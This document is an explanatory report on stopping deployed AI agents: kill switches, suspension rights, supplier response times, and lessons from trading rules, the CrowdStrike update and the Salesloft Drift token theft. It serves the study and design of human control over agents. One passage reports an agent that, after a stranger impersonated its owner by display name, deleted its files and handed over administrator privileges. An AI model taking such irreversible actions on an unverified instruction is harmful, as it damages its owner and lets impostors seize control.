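# Kill switches and suspension rights for deployed AI agents: response times and supplier duties during incidents

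## What it means to stop an AI agent, and who is able to do it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that carries out tasks by acting through tools, accounts or other software. If an agent gets a refund policy wrong, it pays out the money and may keep paying until someone stops it, whereas a chatbot making the same mistake misinforms a shopper. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

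Organisations usually get their AI agents from another company, so they only partly control the means of stopping one. Kill switches and suspension rights can give them more control. A kill switch is a technical control outside the agent that stops it from acting, whatever the agent does or outputs. A suspension right is a contractual right to have the agent, or some of its functions, stopped temporarily without ending the contract.

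Laws on stopping dangerous machinery go back well over a century; in 1893, the US Congress required railroads to fit continuous brakes. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) reviews that history and argues that a stop is an institutional practice as much as a device. Someone needs the ability to interrupt the machine, permission to do so, and enough evidence to justify it. On an escalator this is fairly simple, because anyone nearby can see the hazard and press the red button. With an AI agent, the developer, the organisation using it and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system.

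### The firms behind one refund

Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin and describes how it handles a complaint about damaged goods. Fin asks the shopper for an order number and retrieves the order from Shopify, the platform that runs the online store. A short piece of fixed code checks whether the return window is still open. Fin then asks for a description or photograph of the damage. If the damage is confirmed and the refund is below the shop's limit ($100 in Intercom's example), Fin approves the refund and pays it through Stripe, a payment processor, with no employee involved. Above the limit, Fin collects the details and passes the case to a person.

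The shop is the customer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own operations. EU law calls it the deployer. The shop writes the refund procedure and sets the limit. Intercom is the supplier, the company that provides the agent. Shopify and Stripe are platforms where the shop has its own accounts, and it has given the agent access to both.

Many agents involve one more company, the model provider, whose AI model generates the agent's text and its requests for action. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents and found that only the frontier AI companies and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the rest relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A shop may therefore depend on a model provider with which it has no contract.

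### What each of them can stop

A model cannot make payments itself. Its refund request is only text until a program passes it to Stripe, using credentials, the digital keys that Stripe accepts. Perez rightly emphasizes this distinction between the model and the program, because it means that ordinary software measures, such as closing an account, revoking a key or cutting a connection, can stop an agent regardless of what the model outputs.

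He lists six places where someone can stop a running agent, from the model down to the processors and the power supply. A shop has no influence over the last two. The table below adapts the other four to a refund agent and adds credentials and the network connection as separate entries. It covers a hosted agent, which runs on its supplier's servers. A customer that runs the agent on its own machines has more of these controls itself.

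| Point of the stop | Who can usually do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The running process | Supplier or its cloud operator; the customer too, if the supplier has built a control for it | Requests already sent to Stripe; the program can also start again elsewhere |
| A single tool, such as refunds | Customer, by changing the agent's settings; supplier | All the agent's other work; the program may retry or use another tool |
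| Credentials | Customer, in its own Stripe or Shopify account; the platform | Conversations with shoppers, and actions on any platform whose keys still work |
| Network connection | Supplier; the platform, by refusing the traffic | The program itself, and anything it can still reach |
| Access to the model | Model provider; supplier | Actions the program has already begun |

The shop's best option is often credential revocation, which means cancelling the keys, tokens or accounts that let an agent reach other systems. Because the Stripe account belongs to the shop, the shop can do this without waiting for the supplier. Revocation is only a partial stop, because the agent may still tell shoppers that their money is on its way.

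The model provider's control is too broad for a problem at a single shop. Intercom reports more than 7,000 customers for Fin, and cutting off a supplier of that size would interrupt service for many businesses that had no problem with refunds.

Stopping an agent at any of these points does not recall actions it has already sent. In-flight actions, which are those already sent or queued when someone orders the stop, may still complete. A completed payment stands unless someone reverses it separately, and the reversal may fail.

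A supplier may also be able to stop an agent but give the customer no control for doing so. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied. They found no documented stop option for four agents that carry out tasks autonomously (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n), and on some enterprise platforms the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. They did not test the products, so undocumented controls may exist, but these would be of little use during an incident to a customer who had not been told about them. The study used public information up to the end of 2025, and some of the products have probably changed since.

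### Pausing, restricting, disabling and terminating

People use "stop" to mean several things. Pausing an agent suspends its work but keeps its place so that it can resume. TechTarget describes a version of this called session quarantine, which holds one problematic thread or queue of transactions and leaves everything else running.

Restricting an agent leaves it running with fewer powers. The shop in the example could lower its automatic refund limit from $100 to zero, so every refund request would go to an employee while the agent kept answering questions about delivery dates.

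Disabling an agent goes further. It ends the agent's processes and removes its access, and someone has to restore both before the agent can work again. For a support agent that issues refunds outside policy, TechTarget suggests disabling the agent, revoking its tools and ending any open sessions.

Terminating the contract ends the customer's legal right to use the service, often after a notice period, but does not by itself halt a running process. It is also usually the wrong thing to do during an incident, because the customer still needs the supplier's logs and engineers.

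The choice among the technical measures depends partly on what the stop would break. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release that operators are trying to prevent, so the law requires a shutdown in a set order. Stopping a refund agent carries no such physical danger, but a hard stop halfway through a refund could leave an order marked as refunded in Shopify that Stripe has never paid. It could also leave a few hundred shoppers waiting for replies.

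### Having the switch and having the right

A customer can have a contractual right to have an agent suspended but no means of stopping it directly. Suppose the shop's contract obliges the supplier to suspend the agent on request, but only the supplier's engineers can do so. On a Sunday night the shop opens a support ticket. The supplier has promised a first response within one hour, which means only that a person will answer the ticket in that time, not that anyone will fix or stop the agent. The refunds continue until an engineer suspends it, even though the shop's right is valid.

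Conversely, a dashboard may have an off button that the contract doesn't mention. The supplier could then remove the button in its next release or restart the agent after an update, and if the button failed, the shop might have no claim to urgent help. Contract wording can close these gaps.

A similar problem can arise inside the customer's organisation. A support worker on the night shift may be the first to see odd refunds and may have the login, but lack the authority to take down a sales channel. California addressed this problem in its oil refineries after the 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond plant. According to Perez, the state's rules now require employers to authorise every employee to recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, and the operator in charge of the unit to order one.

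A person's authority to stop an agent also needs to be checked when they use it. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. This is one reason that typing an instruction to the agent is a weak way to stop it. A stop order should go through a channel that verifies who is giving it.

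Perez had two language models code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of those, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. These are rough judgements by language models about what could have happened. A refund agent belongs to both groups because it is an agent and the harm it does is economic, so its customer would be unwise to rely on only a legal right or only a technical means to stop it.

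### An incident on a timeline

The times below are invented, but the order of events is typical.

| Stage | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 13:40 | The agent starts approving refunds outside the return window |
| Alert | 14:05 | An employee in finance notices an unusual total |
| Decision | 14:25 | The head of support decides to stop the agent |
| Stop order | 14:30 | The shop sends the order to the supplier |
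| Confirmed stop | 14:42 | The supplier has shut the process down, and checks show that nothing is queued and that Stripe and Shopify refuse the agent's keys |
| Recovery | Next morning | The shop corrects the procedure, restores access and restarts the agent |

Stop time, which is 12 minutes here, runs from the order to stop until confirmation that the agent can take no further action. Alert-to-stop time runs from the first alert until the stop takes effect, including the time people take to decide. People usually learn that a stop has taken effect only by checking, so both measurements end at the confirmed stop, and the alert-to-stop time here is 37 minutes. A dashboard that shows the agent as "off" is not sufficient confirmation, because it may record only that someone gave the command.

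Containment is the work of keeping the harm from growing, before anyone removes the cause or restores the service. A supplier that advertises a stop time of seconds is describing only one part of it. Even if the supplier in the example had stopped the agent the instant it received the order, the shop would still have taken 25 minutes after the alert to give that order. Another 25 minutes passed before anyone noticed the problem. Those minutes count towards neither the stop time nor the containment time, and only better monitoring can reduce them.

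Perez gives an example of how long the decision to stop a machine can take even when the switch is in plain view. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. The escalator had a marked, working stop button, but riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing it, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. That July, the same escalator, again with a working button, trapped another person, and someone stopped it within about two minutes.

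### How ready organisations are

ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, governance and security, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields in 2026. Its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports that 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Only 36% said people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, which suggests that in many organisations a stop would have to interrupt actions already under way.

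ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports that only 12% of respondents said their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly, while 39% did not know whether such a document exists. The poll asked about AI systems in general, not agents specifically, and a respondent who does not know the halting time may work with a colleague who does. But the 32% were reporting a belief, and few of them can have checked it if so few organisations run tests. An hour is also a long time for a refund agent to keep running after someone decides to stop it.

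Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) does not measure how many banks lack a kill switch. The compliance-software company surveyed 230 US banking professionals in April 2026 and asked in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared. Of the four options, 38% chose regulatory reporting of AI failures and 34% chose kill-switch protocols. Because the question asked only for the weakest area, a respondent whose bank had a decent switch could still have chosen kill-switch protocols, and one whose bank had no switch could have chosen reporting. Even so, Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026) said the 34% were reporting that the protocols "aren't in place".

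Wolters Kluwer also added the two leading answers together, and the press repeated the total, as in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. That 72% is not the share of banks without a kill switch, because more than half of the respondents it counts gave the other answer. The article itself gives the correct breakdown. In it, Sumeet Chabria, a former technology executive at Bank of America, said that a switch nobody has tested in production is not a control, and that a bank needs a rehearsed plan covering who has the authority, the trigger and the fallback. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warned that pulling an AI system out of payments or fraud screening with no fallback is itself an operational incident. He also doubted that most institutions would know when to use the switch, because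 they have not defined abnormal behaviour.

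## Automated trading: Knight Capital and the rules that require a kill switch

Trading firms had to learn to stop fast software well before companies began using AI agents, and their regulators have written detailed rules about it. One of the costliest failures happened at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software mistakenly bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

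### The server that missed an update

The software was a router that took in a customer's order (the "parent") and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until the parent was complete. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new programme for retail orders on 1 August, and Knight wrote new router code to take part. This code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight also reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

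Power Peg originally had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. The old function could still run, but it would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July 2012, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

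At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. The router generated millions of child orders from 212 customer orders, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

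### Forty-five minutes without a way to halt the router

Senior staff saw when the market opened that something was wrong. A large position was building up in an account that held, among other things, trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The tool for monitoring positions did not display the limits or raise automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

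According to the SEC, Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it misbehaved, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. So they searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Flagged orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse. Undoing the latest change is a sensible response to a bad release, and it would have done little harm if someone had disconnected the router first.

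Knight automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no similar control.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. The eventual loss was $460 million according to the SEC order, or $440 million according to some other accounts. The higher figure averages about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The loss probably grew faster after the failed fix, and the total also depended on the prices at which Knight later got rid of the shares.

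The order does not record when anyone decided to stop the router, so the stop time is unknown. The alert-to-stop time was close to the full 45 minutes if counted from when senior staff saw the positions, or about two and a quarter hours if counted from the first email. Knight ran the router itself and its own technology staff worked on the problem, so it lost no time waiting for a supplier.

Knight had also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised its habit of guarding only against an exact repeat of the last failure.

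### The US rule: limits that block orders

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement and said it was the first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. It requires controls that reject orders if they would take the broker or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, or if they look erroneous or duplicated. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

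The rule does not use the words "kill switch", and its main protection is a limit that takes effect before an order leaves the firm, so nobody has to notice a problem or decide what to do. Knight built up positions at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so a working $2 million limit on the account would have blocked further orders almost at once, far faster than a person could have decided to stop them.

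A broker still needs a way to stop its systems when the limits fail. The SEC treated this as part of the rule's general requirement for reasonable controls and counted Knight's lack of guidance on disconnecting the router as one of its violations.

FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, published its latest oversight report in December 2025. The report found that some firms were still setting unreasonable credit and capital thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*.

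### The EU rule: an explicit power to cancel

EU law requires a kill switch by name for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it is connected to. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, trader or client was responsible for each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

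This power alone would not have saved Knight. Its losses came from executed trades, and cancelling waiting orders would not have stopped the router from sending more. Articles 14 and 15 of RTS 6 deal with stopping the system itself. Article 15 requires a limit on how many times a trading strategy can repeat. Once it reaches the limit, the system must switch off automatically and stay off until a designated employee turns it back on. Article 14 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market, and to have another way of managing the orders and positions it leaves behind.

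Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", but the rule sets no fixed deadline for this. At Knight's average rate of loss, a five-second delay would have cost about $850,000, and taking 12 minutes to stop, as in the refund example, would have cost more than $120 million.

The rules require that compliance staff always have direct access to the kill switch or be able to contact someone who does. Regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the staff who monitor trading. Firms must periodically test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another in an emergency.

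Every year, firms must test the controls, including the kill switch, at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Knight's monitoring tool lagged when trading was heavy, so it might well have failed such a test.

Article 4 makes a firm fully responsible for meeting these requirements even when it buys or outsources the software. The firm must have enough knowledge and documentation to meet them.

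### Bought-in algorithms and the reviews of 2025 and 2026

The power to cancel orders has applied since January 2018, and Better Regulation's legal database entry, *Article 12 Kill functionality*, lists no known changes to it. Regulators have recently paid more attention to how firms apply RTS 6, particularly when another company supplies the algorithm.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) advises in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026) that outsourcing contracts should give a firm the "unconditional capacity to monitor, suspend, or terminate algorithmic trading where necessary". The firm should not need the supplier's consent or help to do this. The guidance is not binding, but it covers almost exactly the situation of a company that gets an AI agent from a supplier.

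ESMA also accepts that a firm may have no direct control over a supplier's system. In that case, the firm can meet some technical requirements through a contract in which the supplier commits to comply with them. This seems to conflict with the advice on suspension. Most likely, a firm can rely on the supplier's promises about how the algorithm works but should keep its own power to stop it.

Firms seem to handle bought-in software less well than their own. The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU, and its Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed ten trading firms against it. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found that all ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but some had left IT outsourcing out of their self-assessments. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some had a poor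 technical understanding of how those algorithms were developed. The FCA does not say how many firms had each weakness. Its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a later reply to an information request, disclosed that it had required two of the firms to give attestations, which the FCA uses to make sure that firms correct their shortcomings.

### Why the firm, the broker and the exchange each have a switch

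Some investors trade through a broker's connection to an exchange, using the broker's trading code. In the EU, up to three organisations may therefore be able to stop the same order.

| Who holds the switch | What it can stop | When it is most useful |
|---|---|---|
| The trading firm | Its own unexecuted orders on every exchange, or those of one algorithm | The firm notices the fault and its systems still respond |
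| The broker | All orders from a client, or the client's access to the market | The client has not noticed the fault or will not act |
| The exchange | A member's unexecuted orders on that exchange | The member cannot delete its own orders, or the exchange or a regulator has suspended it |

Each switch covers a weakness in the others. The trading firm knows which algorithm sent an order, but the fault that caused the bad orders may also have disabled the firm's controls. A broker can act without the client's agreement. RTS 6 requires the broker to run its own checks on every client order, and only the broker may change the limits.

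The exchange can cancel a firm's orders as a last resort. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), a companion standard for trading venues, requires an exchange to cancel a member's orders on request if the member is technically unable to do so. The exchange must also be able to cancel erroneous duplicate orders. But it can cancel only the orders on its own books, and a router like Knight's sends orders to several venues.

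### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

The trading controls work regardless of how a firm generates its orders. ESMA notes that some firms already use generative AI and other advanced techniques to produce trading signals, and it expects them to account for the risks when they set their limits. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but the same control will block an oversized order whether a simple formula or a language model produced it. The rules are difficult to apply to AI agents because of the kinds of action that agents take.

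Every trading order has a security, a price and a quantity, so a computer can add orders up and compare the total with a limit. Orders also leave a firm through a small number of gateways. The FCA found that many firms placed their checks on an internal server, which blocked any order that failed them. But an AI agent with access to email, a customer database and a payment account can act through at least three channels, and a refund, a deleted record and a misleading message have no common unit in which to add them up.

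Trading firms can also cancel an order until someone trades against it, whereas many of an agent's actions take effect immediately. Even after a trade has executed, the firm can usually make the opposite trade and accept a loss, as Knight had to do on a huge scale. A company cannot make a similar correction after its agent has emailed customers' private data to a stranger.

A refund agent resembles a trading system more than most agents do, because each refund has an amount and goes through one payment processor. The shop in the earlier example capped automatic refunds at $100 each. Under that cap, the agent could still wrongly pay 500 refunds of $90, a total of $45,000. ESMA likewise warns trading firms that checking each child order is insufficient and that they must also check the running total, in case the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. The shop could set an hourly limit on total refunds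 and cut off the agent's access to Stripe when refunds reach that limit, until a named employee restores access. A short piece of fixed code between the agent and Stripe could do this.

A five-second alert would be harder to copy, because the shop would have to define in advance what counts as abnormal, in terms a computer can check. An unusually high total is easy to detect. A refund outside the return window looks like any other payment in Stripe, so the shop would have to compare it with the original order to find the error. If the agent gives customers bad advice, there may be no quick automatic check.

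The rules about people and contracts are easier to adopt because they depend much less on what the software does. A shop can keep someone with authority to stop the agent always reachable, test the phone numbers on a Sunday night, and record which agent took each action. It can also insist on the right to suspend the agent without the supplier's consent. US brokers may soon face similar expectations. According to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA's latest report suggests that AI agents may need new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems.

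The shop cannot count on the outside safeguards that financial markets have. Stripe and Shopify can cut off an agent's access, but the trading rules do not require them to watch for its mistakes or to cancel its actions when the shop cannot. The shop has to arrange any such help before an incident.

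## Software incident response: the CrowdStrike update of 2024 and the Salesloft Drift breach of 2025

Most companies outside financial markets are not subject to a rule like RTS 6 on how to stop faulty software. They rely on incident response, in which an organisation notices a problem, limits the harm, restores the service and learns from what happened. The standard US guide is SP 800-61, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, which issued revision 3 in April 2025. The guide is voluntary for private companies.

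Two large incidents strained that routine because they began at a supplier. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. In August 2025 an attacker used keys stolen from Drift, an AI chat product, to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of hundreds of companies.

### The routine NIST recommends

The 2012 version of the guide divided the work into preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and a review afterwards. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, kept all of these steps but grouped them under broader headings. They say organisations should share lessons as they learn them, because incidents were once rare but are now frequent, and recovery that used to take a day or two now often takes weeks or months.

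Much of the preparation is deciding who may do what. The organisation's policy should state which roles have authority to disconnect or shut down systems, and senior managers may keep the decision for critical services. The organisation should also keep tested backups and rehearse its plan, if possible with its main suppliers.

Detection covers suppliers' activity as well as the organisation's own systems. Staff declare an incident when events meet criteria the organisation set in advance. The guide covers cybersecurity incidents, which it defines mainly as threats to information or systems "without lawful authority", so it might not cover mistakes an AI agent makes while using authorised access. For example, a refund agent that misreads the returns policy is using access that the shop gave it. Unless the shop adds agent errors to its own criteria, staff on the night shift may treat a run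 of bad refunds as an accounting query rather than an incident.

Nelson and colleagues suggest automating some containment actions while letting staff choose others by hand. They also suggest considering how long each measure should last, since an emergency workaround might need to be removed within hours and a temporary one within two weeks. They warn that delaying containment to watch an attacker and gather evidence, as responders sometimes do, can be dangerous because the attacker may use the time to reach other systems.

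Before a system goes back into use, staff should fix the root cause and check that the restored system works properly. They should then write a report on the incident, the response and the lessons.

The guide's advice on suppliers is mostly about contracts. A contract should require the supplier to disclose incidents and should divide responsibilities clearly, including whether the supplier may make operational decisions for the customer, such as immediately deactivating a service. Nelson and colleagues suggest that customers consider authorising suppliers to contain certain incidents automatically, and note that a supplier may detect an attack sooner because it can compare events across many customers. But suppliers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, so an attacker who breaks into a supplier may get that access too.

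NIST sets no time limit for containment and no minimum level of supplier help. A customer that wants either has to negotiate it, apart from any deadlines the law imposes.

### Severity levels and the people on call

Because no team can handle everything at once, Nelson and colleagues advise against dealing with incidents in the order they arrive. Organisations usually give each incident a severity level, which determines how quickly it is handled and by whom. The level can depend on how important the system is, how much harm the incident is doing and how hard recovery will be. A shop might give the highest level to an agent that is paying wrong refunds, and a lower level to one that is quoting last month's delivery charges.

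A top-severity incident normally goes to on-call staff, who take turns being reachable outside working hours. NIST also suggests naming one person, the incident lead, to coordinate the response, so that engineers do not undo each other's work and everyone knows whom to ask.

The organisation should decide beforehand who receives status updates and when. NIST recommends regular updates but doesn't specify an interval. A shop could ask its supplier for an update every 30 minutes during incidents at the top severity level, even if nothing has changed. Each update should give the status of every action under way and when the supplier expects to finish it. If the supplier expects to need another hour, the shop can revoke the agent's Stripe key itself instead of waiting.

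### What a 15-minute response buys

Large cloud suppliers publish first-response times for each severity level. These are the times for the most severe cases.

| Supplier | Support plan | First response |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Business Support+ (from $29 a month) | Under 30 minutes |
| AWS | Enterprise Support (from $5,000 a month) | Under 15 minutes |
| AWS | Unified Operations (from $50,000 a month) | Under 5 minutes |
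| Microsoft Azure | Standard or ProDirect | Under 1 hour |
| Microsoft Azure | Azure Rapid Response | Under 15 minutes |
| Google Cloud | Premium Support (2024 figure) | 15 minutes |

Microsoft measures response time from when the customer submits the request until an engineer makes contact and starts work. Google Cloud allows two hours for its second-highest priority. AWS called its figures "target response times" when it announced its plans, and on its support page it promises only "every reasonable effort" to meet the 30-minute and 15-minute times. For the five-minute plan, AWS says that how well its engineers resolve a case depends on what they know about the customer's system. If the customer has not set up the system for alarms, the engineers start with general health data and whatever the customer can tell them.

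Suppose a refund agent is issuing four wrong refunds of $60 every minute, or $240 a minute. At 14:30 the shop opens a ticket with the agent's supplier, which has promised a first response within 15 minutes. An engineer replies at 14:42 and asks for some order numbers. She then finds that only another team can suspend the agent, and that team does so at 16:10. The supplier has kept its promise, but the agent has paid out $24,000 since the ticket was opened, $21,120 of it after the first response. If the shop had cut off the agent's access to Stripe at 14:32, the loss since 14:30 would have been about $480.

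A solution can come much later than the first response. ImranRana (2026), in *Is there no way to get better support for Azure*, a post on Microsoft's community forum, complained that a ticket at Azure's top severity level had been open for more than five days, at a cost of thousands a day. Another forum member replied that Microsoft guarantees a time for the initial response but not for a resolution. This is one customer's account, and the problem may have been unusually difficult, but the reply describes Microsoft's guarantee correctly.

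A shop whose agent runs on AWS may not be entitled to AWS's response times, because the agent's supplier holds the AWS account. The supplier opens the case and gets the reply, and the shop depends on the supplier to pass on what it learns.

### CrowdStrike: a quick withdrawal and a slow recovery

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike issues new versions of the sensor, which customers can postpone by staying one or two versions behind. It also sends out small files that define the suspicious behaviour the sensor looks for. In July 2024 customers had no similar way to postpone these files.

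According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July. A bug in its automatic checking program had let through bad data. When the sensor loaded the file, it tried to read memory outside its permitted area, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had relied on the checking program because it had stress-tested this type of update in March and released four earlier files without trouble.

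CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. This contained the fault, because Windows computers that connected afterward did not crash. But Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows devices had already crashed, disrupting hospitals and airlines, as TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported. The crashes affected less than 1% of all Windows devices.

The 78 minutes start at the release, so they are neither a stop time nor an alert-to-stop time as defined earlier. CrowdStrike's review gives no time for the first alert or for the decision to withdraw the file. Only CrowdStrike could withdraw the file for everyone, so a customer could not have ordered the withdrawal.

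Some computers that had downloaded the faulty file kept crashing before they could stay online long enough to receive the correction. For these, CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024), an alert issued that day, gave workaround steps that staff had to carry out manually. It also explained how to identify the faulty version of the file and find affected machines. This guidance was useful but left much of the work to customers. The alert also said that CrowdStrike was "operating normally", which was true of its own platform but probably did little to reassure an airline whose computers had crashed.

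CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that customers and partners worked round the clock with the company's teams and restored many systems within hours. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of its pre-update level on the afternoon of 29 July. That was more than ten days after CrowdStrike withdrew the update, or roughly 200 times as long as the withdrawal had taken.

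The 99% figure covers all of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors, including those that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had recovered could have been lower. The number of connected sensors also normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Organizations whose computers are back online may still have a backlog of cancelled flights or postponed appointments.

A supplier can cause a similar problem by changing an AI agent's instructions for all customers at once. If the change made the agent issue wrong refunds, the supplier might reverse it within the hour, but each shop would still have to trace the refunds and try to recover the money. A contractual deadline for stopping the agent would not oblige the supplier to help with that work, so the customer needs a separate promise of help with repairs.

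CrowdStrike promised several changes that would also suit AI agents. It would release these files in stages, starting with a small group of machines (a "canary" deployment), and check for problems before continuing. Customers would be able to choose when and where to install the files and subscribe to release notes. CrowdStrike also promised to test its ability to roll back updates. With a staged release, a supplier that took 78 minutes to react would harm far fewer customers in that time.

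### Salesloft Drift: the theft and the response

Drift, supplied by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to answer visitors. Many of these companies used OAuth tokens to connect Drift to Salesforce, the platform where they keep customer records. An OAuth token is a digital key that gives one application access to an account in another without a password. Salesloft held these tokens on the companies' behalf. An attacker stole the tokens and used the access that the companies had given to Drift, but the chat agent itself did not malfunction.

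Google's threat intelligence team knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025). The timeline below combines the team's own account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), with notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, Salesforce's *Security Advisories*, and a detailed account by Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift.

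| Date in 2025 | What happened | Account |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker enters Salesloft's GitHub account, which holds its code, and later takes customers' tokens from Drift's cloud systems | Salesloft |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
| 9 August | The attacker uses other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts | Larsen and colleagues |
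| 20 August | Salesloft, working with Salesforce, revokes Drift's Salesforce tokens and posts a notice | Larsen and colleagues; Cloudflare |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | Cloudflare |
| 26 August | Google publishes its findings and reports that Salesforce has removed Drift from AppExchange, its app marketplace | Larsen and colleagues |
| 27 August | Salesforce announces that it has disabled the connection to Drift | Salesforce |
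| 28 August | Google confirms the email theft, revokes those tokens and disables Drift's link to Workspace; Salesforce disables all Salesloft integrations | Larsen and colleagues; Salesforce |
| 2 September | Cloudflare notifies its own affected customers | Cloudflare |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline | Salesloft |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online | Salesloft |

Google's account mentions the removal from AppExchange directly after the revocation of 20 August but gives no separate date for it. Removing an app from a marketplace only stops new customers from installing it, so the revocation was the measure that mattered for companies already using Drift.

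### Who could cut the connection

Several organisations could have ended the theft. Salesloft could revoke the OAuth tokens of all its customers at once. Salesforce could block Drift's connection, and Google could do the same for Workspace. Each customer could disable Drift's user account in its own Salesforce system, as Cloudflare did on 25 August.

Nobody used any of these switches until 20 August, two days after the last theft to which Google gives a date. Salesloft said in its first notice that it had detected the problem that same day. It therefore revoked the tokens within a day of learning of the problem, and the long delay was in detecting it.

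Salesloft could not revoke the API keys that some customers managed themselves to connect Drift to other services, so it had to ask those customers to revoke the keys inside each service. To do this, they needed a list of their connections. Salesloft directed them to a Drift settings page that showed the connections, but a customer would be wise to keep its own copy in case the supplier takes the product offline.

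Cloudflare's log shows that there was little time to interrupt the theft itself. The attacker first logged in on 12 August and spent several days exploring, counting records and checking how much data Salesforce would let an application request. The main export began at 11:11:56 UTC on 17 August and was over by 11:15:18. It took three minutes and 22 seconds, so even a five-minute support response would have arrived after it finished.

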